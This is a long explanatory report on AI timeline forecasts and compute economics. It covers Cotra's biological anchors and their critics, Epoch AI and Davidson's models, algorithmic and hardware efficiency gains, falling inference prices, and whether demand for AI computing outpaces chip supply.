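Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020, so testing that estimate means adjusting for improvements since then. If methods have become three times as efficient each year, a rate that the next section examines, they would be about 700 times as efficient after six years. A training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would then be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP using 2020 methods. That would put leading models well past the lifetime anchor and within a factor of three of the short-example anchor.

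Current AI models can complete programming tasks that take a person a week, but world economic growth is nowhere near 30% a year. The lifetime anchor therefore looks too low for transformative AI. However, businesses need time to reorganize around a new technology, so an AI capable of causing such growth could exist for years before the growth appeared in the statistics.

Models trained mostly to predict one token at a time, which is about the shortest a training example can be, now do work that takes people days. This is evidence that short examples teach the skills needed for long tasks, and it supports Cotra's short-example anchor, one of those that require less computing. The evidence is weaker than it would have been in 2023, because reinforcement learning now lets agents practise on long tasks directly. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (February 2026),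 ruled out this anchor because agents had already passed tasks lasting seconds without becoming human-level. That argument confuses METR's horizon, which is the length of the tasks an agent can do, with Cotra's, which is the amount of experience in each training example.

### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that we can learn little about AI from any of these biological quantities, because brains and computers use resources in such different ways. The brain runs on 20 watts, for example, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. On this view, the computing required could be anywhere from modest to enormous depending on how good researchers' methods are, and trends in chip prices can't be used to predict when better methods will be discovered.

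Cotra's neural-network anchors use only the brain's size, combined with measured trends in how much data models need, so they don't assume that AI works like a brain. But even the use of the brain's size now looks doubtful. Kimi K2.6 uses 64 billion FLOP per token, or about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s at a human reading speed of four words a second. That is about 30,000 times less than the model Cotra imagined. The best models are more capable than Kimi K2.6 and their sizes are secret, but they are very unlikely to be 30,000 times larger. Much of what people do at a desk evidently takes far less computation than Carlsmith's estimate for a brain. The abilities that models still lack could require more, though no one has shown that they do.

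Yudkowsky also expected that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first. Alexander concludes in his review that they had not done so by early 2026 and that most progress had followed measurable trends. This is disputable because the reasoning models of 2024 gained a great deal from computing done when they are used, which Cotra's framework leaves out. Either way, Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late an estimate.

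Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how the brain might inform AI, accepts the comparison with the brain but reaches the opposite conclusion to Cotra's. He argues that evolution, which people often liken to training, is more like the researchers who write a learning program, and that a child's experience is the training run. If researchers worked out the brain's learning method, one run might take only the 10²⁴ FLOP of the lifetime calculation, or less if the brain needs fewer operations than Carlsmith's central estimate.

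That would make the hardware for human-level AI very cheap, since New Carlisle could do such a run in about an hour. The main objection is that nobody has the method. Cotra knew of no plausible way to reduce a model's need for data that much within a few years, and thought it odd that, if such a shortcut was within reach, no company had profited from it. Neither point shows that the method is impossible. Byrnes's argument is more useful as a warning that requirements could drop suddenly than for predicting a date, and a company couldn't plan a data centre around it.

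In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved the median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and gave a 15% chance of it arriving by 2030. The reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, faster progress than expected and more confidence that short training examples would be enough.

Alexander traces most of the original error to the growth rate and hardly any to the anchors. Cotra had in effect expected training to become 3.6 times more powerful each year, through more spending, cheaper chips and better methods. Epoch AI later measured the figure at 10.7. The difference arose mainly because methods improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% Cotra had assumed. Cotra had based that assumption largely on one study of image-recognition software, and said at the time that this part of the model had received the least work.

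GPT-3 took roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so reaching 10³⁵ required a 10¹²-fold increase. This takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, so the faster rate brings the date forward from 2042 to 2032. (Cotra's full model gave later dates because it assumed that growth would slow.) If the anchors are wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by only three years at the faster rate. The forecast can therefore be roughly right even if the biology is irrelevant, so a correct date would be weak evidence for the anchors.

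### Text that could pass for a person's

Forecasters have also made estimates that don't rely on comparisons with the brain. In its "direct approach" of 2023, Epoch AI used the scaling laws described in the previous section to estimate how much computing it would take to train a model whose writing is impossible to tell from a person's. The argument is that an AI that could write a research paper indistinguishable from a scientist's could do at least the part of the scientist's work that appears in the paper.

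The calculation uses a model's excess loss, the part above the floor of 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. This measures how much each token gives the model away, on average. An ideal judge who wants to be 99% sure needs about this much text:

**tokens needed = 4.6 ÷ (loss − 1.69)**

If a developer spent 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining as efficiently as possible, the formula gives an excess loss of about 0.085. An ideal judge would then recognize the model's text after 54 tokens, or about 40 words. For the judge to need a full 10,000-token paper, the excess loss would have to fall to 0.00046, which would take 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP.

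People are much worse than ideal judges, and Epoch AI allowed for this. If a person needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge, the training run has to reach an excess loss of only 0.023, which takes about 2.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This assumption about how closely people read reduces the estimate by a factor of 100 billion. Such judgments vary greatly in practice. In a survey included in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults spotted AI-generated images from early versions of Midjourney 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to chance.

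Epoch AI presented the result as an upper bound because an AI can do a job without imitating how people do it, just as a calculator does sums differently from a person. The models of 2026 support this view, since they complete week-long programming tasks with far less training than the formula requires for a research paper that can't be told apart from a person's. But the approach doesn't account for what those models gained from reinforcement learning, which can make a model's text less like a person's. A finished paper also doesn't show how its writer chose the question or dropped the weak ideas, which the models in Hong's test did badly.

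### When AI joins the research

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a "compute-centric" model in 2023 that uses a stricter definition. It forecasts when AI will be able to do every cognitive task as well as a human professional. In Davidson's central case, training such an AI with 2020 methods takes 10³⁶ FLOP, ten times Cotra's central estimate.

Davidson's main addition was to model the path to that point. AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need a ten-thousandth of the full amount. As AI took over more tasks, companies would invest more in it, and AI would speed up the research that improves both chips and methods. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth that forecasters then expected, crossing this 10,000-fold gap would take about seven years. Davidson expected these feedbacks to shorten that to about three years.

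Alexander reports that Davidson's model originally put human-level AI in 2043, but gives 2030 with Epoch AI's measured growth rates. This does little to confirm the other forecasts, because Davidson took the training requirement from the same method as Cotra's anchors, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. If the anchors are wrong, Davidson's more elaborate model also starts from the wrong training requirement.

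In his model, Davidson expected AI to be capable of a fifth of cognitive work once training runs reached 10³² FLOP in 2020 terms. If leading runs are now worth about 4 × 10³⁰, they are still some 25 times short. It is hard to say whether today's agents can already do a fifth of cognitive work, because nobody has measured the share of the economy's tasks that they could do. Their record on programming and mathematics suggests that they may have passed that level early in some fields, but their record on Epoch AI's own office work suggests otherwise.

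*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses METR's time horizons, a measure of what agents can do, rather than biology to estimate how much more effective compute an AI needs before it can take over programming at an AI company. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls this milestone the Automated Coder and defines it as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. Between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster in the group that published the model, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. People could recognize this milestone when it came, but it covers only one occupation.

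### The largest run of 2030

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a developer could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, with electricity supply as the tightest limit. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. If training methods became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2030, such a run would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, close to Cotra's anchor with medium-length examples. This is why forecasts based on the anchors now tend to fall around 2030.

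Completing a run of that size in 100 days, with chips working at 40% of their stated speed, would take about 58 million H100-equivalents, or some 80 data centres like New Carlisle. Spreading the run over more time, or using lower-precision arithmetic, would reduce the hardware needed several-fold.

Growth would also slow. The computing used in the largest training runs would increase 400-fold in the five years after Grok 4, or about 3.3-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year since 2020. At the old rate, the largest run of mid-2030 would take about 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, eight times what Epoch AI thought feasible.

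Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth would do to agents. In their model, an agent's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. Researchers improve the method by running experiments, which also take computing. A company whose computing grows more slowly therefore loses twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Because time horizons and OpenAI's research computing both grew at steady rates from 2018 or 2019 to 2025, the model implies a simple rule:

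**growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research compute**

Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long. The results fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale well over about four orders of magnitude, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When the extra experiments are included, the group's figures imply that ten times the research compute gives a horizon nearly eight times as long.

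They then used OpenAI's spending projections, under which its computing grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Agents that complete month-long software tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress comes after 2028.

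The delays depend heavily on the shape of the curve. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the levelling off among the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. Adding human researchers to their model made little difference. If compute growth halved while hiring continued, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

Agents' time horizon reached a 40-hour working week by November 2026, earlier than forecast. Whitfill and colleagues took seven months as the long-run doubling time. Even without a slowdown, that rate would have taken agents from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 to 40 hours around the start of 2028.

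More hardware alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. Compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate in the past, so under the proportional rule, computing would have to grow about tenfold a year for the horizon to do the same. Epoch AI finds that spending on computing has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Cheaper chips account for some of the gap, but not most of it. Developers have also moved a larger share of their computing into reinforcement learning, and AI now helps write the code for their experiments.

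Whitfill and colleagues assumed that last effect would not occur. Their model holds only while computing limits research more than labour does, and they say it would fail if AI researchers began to drive progress by themselves. The results of 2026 don't prove that this has happened. If the shift towards reinforcement learning is the main cause of those results, Ord's point about budgets applies, and growth could fall back towards the rate that hardware supports once the shift ends. If AI labour is the cause, slower growth in hardware would delay month-long agents by much less than Whitfill and colleagues expected.

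## How far do better methods and chips reduce the need?

The same AI task takes less hardware every year. The evidence roughly suggests that the cost of that hardware has recently fallen by a factor of four or five a year. Total spending on AI chips has kept rising anyway, because people have found more uses for them.

The savings come from four sources. Better training methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing. Smaller models and sparse models, such as mixtures of experts, take less computing to run. Better serving software gets more output from the same chips, and better chips do more computing per dollar.

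### Between twice and sixty times a year

The threefold yearly improvement used above to restate today's training runs in 2020 terms is close to a much-cited estimate from 2024. Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and found that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, Ho, who works at Epoch AI, had raised this to a best guess of about ten times a year once all training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50.

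The range is wide because nobody observes efficiency directly. One method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and measure how quickly the required compute fell. This often relies on a handful of models, whose training compute outsiders have to estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this method and averages the rates for different levels of ability, with weights the author chose by judgment.

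The other method fits a statistical model to compute, ability and release date together. Ho's 2024 paper did this and assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times too fast. A simpler check is to compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same training compute but does much worse on a standard set of exam questions. This comparison implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

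Ho suspects much of the gain comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of training a small model to imitate a large one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so this saving helps followers much more than leaders. The leaders have mostly used their savings to build more capable models, and Epoch AI finds training costs are still rising 3.5-fold a year.

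### Gains that appear only at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with up to 29 million parameters, and removed one algorithmic improvement at a time to see how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the computing.

They also compared a modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target. Multiplying the gains from the separate improvements would have predicted 21.7 times less, so the improvements partly overlap. At a harder target, which takes more compute, the transformer's advantage grew to 29 times.

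If that advantage keeps growing at the same pace, it reaches 352-fold at the size of a typical notable training run in 2023. The revised recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, which also matters more in larger runs, adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two improvements that depend on size make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. A developer who kept training at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny run, might have seen only 20-fold progress over the decade. Chips that follow Moore's law improve 32-fold in ten years.

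If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers got most of the measured savings from better methods only because they were also using more and more compute. A halt in hardware growth would then have slowed the savings too, which weakens the case that better methods will replace hardware. Past rates of improvement are also a weak guide to how much compute the next method will save, because they depend on which model is used for comparison. Mixture-of-experts models seem to improve by 63% a year against an LSTM, since the gap widens as training runs grow, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

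The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The experiments used a tiny fraction of the compute in a real training run, and the transformer's advantage may not keep growing across such a large gap. Ho also points out that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. The study covers pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves out recent reinforcement learning and the cost of running a finished model.

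*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another reading of the same result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme case in which *A* is the quality of the methods and *T* is the training compute:

**capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T***

With *A* at 100 and *T* at 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* changes nothing, while doubling *T* raises capability to 400. In this case, better methods don't help until there is more hardware. But researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If chips became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at a fixed scale, though nobody knows how many exist.

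### Running a finished model for less

GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. Five years later, gpt-oss-20b scored higher while using only 3.6 billion per token, a 49-fold reduction, or about 2.1-fold a year. This is only one pair of models, and the newer one reasons at length before it answers, so the saving in computing per answer is smaller. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a broader sign of the same trend, reporting that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

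Sparse models, also called mixtures of experts, save arithmetic but not memory space, because the chips must hold every expert, even those a given token doesn't use. Sparsity also seems to save money only above a certain model size. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that sparse models were often the cheapest open models at moderate and high levels of ability, while dense models were cheaper at the lowest levels. The paper suggests that an expert stops being useful below some minimum size. The sparse models in its sample were also newer, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

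Gains from serving software are harder to express as a yearly rate because they come as separate fixes. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* counts more than 50 improvements that companies contributed to public serving programs in the benchmark's first months. Some of these gains can happen only once. A server that already reuses 96% of its input from the cache has little left to gain from better reuse. In Epoch AI's model of inference, chips reached about 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, so software could at most roughly triple the speed of reading from memory. Going further would require reading less data for each token.

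The rate of improvement is best measured for chips. Epoch AI divided the stated performance of AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, and found that a dollar bought 49% more computing each year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36–66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales.

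Those figures cover only the chips, not servers, buildings or electricity. They also depend on profit margins. Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.6 times as much computing per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025, partly because Epoch AI counts its cost as what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of Nvidia chips includes Nvidia's margin. The gains may be larger than 49% for agents, since Li finds that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year when its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

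### From 30 cents to 0.04 cents

Most claims that AI is getting rapidly cheaper rely on prices. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026).

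The example comes from a larger study, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), used six benchmarks but measured the price per token, which misses any change in how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) followed the list prices of hundreds of models and adjusted them for ability, as statisticians adjust computer prices for quality.

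| Study | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | A token from a model that reaches a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | A token from the models on sale, adjusted for ability | 1.7-fold |

The 900-fold fall is the fastest for any single milestone. Epoch AI noted at the time that the steepest falls were also the most recent and might not last. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest, by 75-fold a year, just after models first reach a level of ability. Two years later, the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

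Zhu's much lower figure reflects the whole market rather than its cheapest models. It is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 10% to a 59% fall each year, and the index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but this is weak evidence against Roodman's result because the token counts came from a single date and covered few of the cheapest models.

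Prices can also fall without any reduction in computing. If a company charges $10 for a job that takes $2 of computing, and a rival forces the price down to $4, the customer pays 60% less but the job still takes the same amount of computing. A company with patient investors might even charge $1 and take a loss. A company can also halve the computing a job takes but leave the price unchanged and keep the savings as profit.

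Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to remove these effects. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They measured how fast prices fell for open models alone, then divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about threefold a year from better models and software. They support this with a study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 with the hardware held constant. But if that gain covers the whole two years, it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

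Taking the threefold estimate and Epoch AI's 49% for chips gives

3 × 1.49 ≈ 4.5

so the hardware cost of a fixed task would fall about 4.5-fold a year. Over four years, that is a 400-fold fall. A plan for 2030 that used the cost per task of 2026 would then overestimate the hardware for today's tasks by a factor of 400. The estimate comes from benchmark questions and may not hold for agents, which have to work through many steps.

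Customers also may not stick to today's tasks. In the same price study, the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per run.

### Small models for most steps

Many of an agent's steps are narrow jobs, such as choosing a file to open, filling in a tool request or summarizing what a tool returned. Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued in 2025 that small models are good enough for most agent work and cost less. If a small model needs a tenth of the compute and handles 80% of the steps, total compute falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 28% of its original level. Even if the small model used no compute, the remaining steps would still take 20%, so the total could fall at most fivefold.

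A small model's advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, and Siraj and Barbati derive the point at which it disappears. If each step uses energy *e* and succeeds with probability *p*, an agent that must get all *n* steps right uses *n* × *e* ÷ *pⁿ* of energy for each completed task. Setting this equal for a small and a large model gives

**crossover length = log(*e* large ÷ *e* small) ÷ log(*p* large ÷ *p* small)**

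In the earlier example, the 95% reliable model uses a tenth of the energy of the 99% reliable one, and it loses its energy advantage at 56 steps. Halving the small model's energy use moves that point to 73 steps. Raising its reliability to 98% instead moves it to 227, so improving reliability is the better first step toward using small models for long tasks.

Siraj and Barbati tested this with 15 open models on two kinds of artificial task for agents and measured the chips' energy use. At 20 steps, a 3-billion-parameter model used a tenth as much energy per completed task as a 27-billion one. At 100 steps, an 8-billion model used little more than a quarter as much as a 1.7-billion one. The predicted crossover between smaller and larger models fell within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases.

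Comparing only energy use makes the small model look better than it is near the crossover. At 56 steps, it would succeed only 6% of the time, compared with 57% for the large model, and someone would have to notice the failures and wait for the retries. Siraj and Barbati therefore calculate separate crossovers for time and money.

Their result counts against using a small model for everything, but Belcak's case is stronger for agents that mix models. Such an agent could give routine steps to a small model and keep the large one for planning and difficult decisions. Switching between models adds computation, because one model generally can't use another's KV cache. After each switch, the new model has to process any context it hasn't already processed, and with a context of 100,000 tokens that could cancel much of the computation saved on a short step. Small models look best for work that an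 agent can hand over with little context and check afterwards, such as searching a folder or extracting a table.

### January 2025

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek gave investors reason to think the industry had bought too many chips. In December 2024 it released V3, which Epoch AI considered the best open pretrained model at the time. Training V3 took a tenth of the compute used for Meta's Llama 3. DeepSeek had compressed the KV cache, improved its mixture of experts and trained the model to predict several tokens at once. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that matched OpenAI's o1.

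On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Many investors had concluded that if a good model could be this cheap, AI companies would need far fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, predicted instead that people would use more AI as it became cheaper.

The investors' argument had several weaknesses. DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of about $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not the experiments before it. Experiments can take more computing than anything else, as they did at OpenAI in 2024. R1 also wrote long chains of reasoning before answering, so although it was cheap to train, it used more computing for each question. Because DeepSeek published its methods, competitors with more chips could use them to train better models.

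Zhu's price index had one of its largest monthly falls in February 2025, and R1 accounted for about a third of it. Even so, chip purchases kept growing. Epoch AI's estimates add up to $38.5 billion spent on AI chips in the last quarter of 2024 and $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after inflation. The computing power purchased grew faster, about 2.8-fold, because newer chips did more per dollar.

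Buyers often order chips months ahead, so sales in early 2025 are weak evidence of how they reacted to DeepSeek. By the end of the year they had had time to cut back but hadn't. Growth was slower, though, than in the year before DeepSeek's release, when spending rose 2.5-fold and computing power 3.6-fold. The slowdown may have come from limited factory capacity or from the larger starting point. Nobody can observe what demand would have been without R1, so the episode can't show whether the model raised or lowered it. But a tenfold saving in training one good model was not enough to shrink the market within a year.

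### Five times the use, or twenty

Nadella was referring to an old argument. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Economists call the extra use that efficiency causes the rebound effect. For agents, the arithmetic is

**total compute = number of tasks × compute per task**

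If compute per task falls tenfold and people run the same number of tasks, total compute falls by 90%. If they run five times as many tasks, it falls by only 50%, so the rebound in use cancels 44% of the expected saving. If they run ten times as many, total compute stays the same, and if they run twenty times as many, it doubles.

Total compute has clearly grown. According to a data insight on Epoch AI's *Publications* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

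Falling costs may not have caused most of the growth, even though it looks like the twentyfold case. Models also became able to do jobs that earlier ones couldn't do at any price, and companies spent heavily on training and experiments. A large fall in price with little change in what models can do would be a better test. The 2026 market comes close to that, and the result is less favourable to chip makers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that cheaper tokens had not brought a rush of demand for the best models, and that AI companies had been forced to cut prices. Citadel Securities saw a market divided between a few technology firms that pay for the leading models and the rest of the economy, which uses "everyday" AI.

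Demand for chips can still be strong when revenue is weak. If companies cut their prices tenfold by accepting thinner margins, and use grows fivefold, their revenue halves while the computing they need rises fivefold. The rebound calculation works only when the compute per task has fallen, so a chip buyer can't tell from falling prices alone whether it applies.

The rebound is probably weak for jobs with a natural limit. A company that already uses AI to sort all its incoming mail won't receive ten times as much mail because sorting gets cheaper. Agents' demand has more room to grow, because they can use the savings to do more computing on each task. Voting among 20 proposals at every step, as in the web-browsing experiments described earlier, uses about 20 times as many tokens, so even if each token needed a tenth of the computing, the total would about double.

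Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Li's estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once on leading models. Working without a break, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. A tenfold saving in computing per agent, which would take about two years at threefold a year, would raise that to between 1.4 and 7.2 billion employees on the same chips, compared with a world labour force of about 3.7 billion. Agents could use some of those hours for repeated attempts and checks, but people would still have to want the results, and Stewart calls that demand the open question.

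The rebound may be weaker than it has looked so far, because computing budgets have also been growing. If Anthropic's spending on computing, now almost $40 billion a year, kept quadrupling every year, it would pass $2.5 trillion in three years, more than any company earns. Once budgets stop growing, the computing that companies buy can grow only as fast as chips improve, recently about 49% a year, even if people want agents to do many more tasks.

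## Is demand for computing growing faster than supply?

In 2026, customers wanted more AI computing than providers could supply, at least for the most capable models and the longest jobs. It is harder to tell whether the gap is widening, because most measures of demand count the tokens that providers processed, and providers can process only as many as their chips allow. Estimates of demand growth range from about twofold to a thousandfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about threefold a year.

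### A hundred times, then a million

The highest figures come from Jensen Huang's speeches at Nvidia's annual conference. In March 2025, he said the computation needed for agents and reasoning was "easily 100 times more than we thought we needed this time last year" (Fortune, 2025). He was comparing the need with an earlier expectation, so the figure doesn't mean that use had grown a hundredfold.

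Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, shows how Huang arrived at a factor of 100. A model that reasons step by step writes 10 times as many tokens. The hardware then has to work 10 times as fast to keep users from losing patience, which gives 10 × 10 = 100.

This counts the same work twice. Suppose an answer used to have 500 tokens and took 10 seconds at 50 tokens per second. The new answer has 5,000 tokens and also takes 10 seconds, at 500 tokens per second. The hardware does ten times as much work in the same time, so on this reasoning the provider needs ten times as much hardware.

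In the Vera Rubin results mentioned earlier, though, each token used about 61 times as much hardware when users got five times the speed. That is an extreme case, because the faster test handled only five requests at a time, and an agent that works unattended for hours doesn't need such speed. Huang also suggested that a model might write 100 times as many tokens, which would give the same total without the second step.

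A year later, Huang gave larger estimates, according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). He estimated that the computing needed for each piece of work had risen about 10,000-fold in two years, as AI went from answering questions to reasoning and then to acting as an agent, and that usage had probably risen 100-fold. He multiplied the two to get a millionfold increase, which he called "the feeling that we all have".

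As a statement about computing that anyone actually did, this is impossible. Epoch AI finds that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about elevenfold in two years:

1,000,000 ÷ 3.3² ≈ 92,000

Other changes would have had to supply the missing factor of 92,000. If companies had moved chips from other work until agents' share rose from 1% to 100%, and had also raised the chips' output from 10% to 50% of their stated speed, the computing used for agents would have grown by another factor of 500. Even these very generous assumptions leave a gap of more than 180-fold. Better methods can't fill it, because they let chips finish more tasks with the same computing, and the claim is about the amount of computing.

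The 10,000-fold increase is more believable as a comparison between one new job and one old one than as an average across all requests. Bai and colleagues found that a coding agent used 3,500 times as many tokens as a model solving a single reasoning problem, and some agents now run for much longer. But most requests use far less computing. If 1% of requests need 10,000 times as much computing as before and the rest stay the same, the average rises only about 100-fold.

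Huang may also have used "demand" to mean the amount of computing people would use if capacity were unlimited. He went on to say that OpenAI and Anthropic could earn more if they had more capacity, which is probably true. But that amount can't be determined without a price, and Huang didn't give one.

Nvidia's orders are a better guide to what customers would pay for. In March 2026, Huang said that a year earlier the company had seen about $500 billion of purchase orders and "very high confidence demand" for its two newest chip generations through 2026. The figure was now at least $1 trillion through 2027, double the earlier total but over a period that ran a year longer, and he expected supply to fall short.

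Huang also said that cloud companies were charging more to rent Ampere chips, which Nvidia had started shipping about six years earlier. Rents for old chips should normally fall, because each new generation does more for the money. Rising rents would therefore be much stronger evidence of a shortage than the millionfold figure, although the claim comes from the company that sells the chips.

### Thirty-two billion tokens a minute

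In its May 2026 study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI put Google's traffic at 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its products. It also cited the technology newsletter Exponential View's estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter across all providers, or about 5 billion per second. Both totals had grown about tenfold in a year.

Google's traffic from outside developers, whose software, including agents, calls its models through an API, has grown more slowly. This traffic rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to over 10 billion in the fourth, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached nearly 32 billion, up 40% in three months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 4.6-fold growth in a year.

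The difference may be partly because Google's total includes the AI summaries in its search results, which Google can show whether or not anyone asks for them. Part of the tenfold growth may therefore reflect Google's choices more than customer demand. The API figure covers only one company, so it may reflect developers switching to or from competitors as well as changes in overall demand.

The number of people using the Gemini app grew by about half over the year. If the number of API users grew at a similar rate, most of the API's extra tokens came from heavier use rather than from new users.

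Software engineers are among the heaviest users. Epoch AI cites reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which it converts to around 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers said they used AI every day. Epoch AI estimates that if all the daily users used AI the way Meta's or Apple's staff do, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025 could supply 20 billion tokens per second if requests were short, but 500 million with the longest requests, or about 1.8 billion after the rough correction for caching made earlier. Whether these engineers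 alone would cause a shortage depends mostly on how long their agents' contexts are.

The top of that range assumes that 14 million engineers each spend $300 a day, which comes to more than $1 trillion over a year of 250 working days. Apple's $300 is an allowance, so actual spending may be far lower.

The heaviest recorded use is inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using over $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, agents had run for less total time than the staff worked.

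According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending has recently doubled roughly every month. That growth can't last long, because another year of it would take the median researcher from $600 to about $2.5 million a day. The API price also includes whatever margin OpenAI charges. These researchers don't pay for the tokens themselves, so the figures are best read as a sign of what skilled people do with agents when someone else provides the computing. Even then, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

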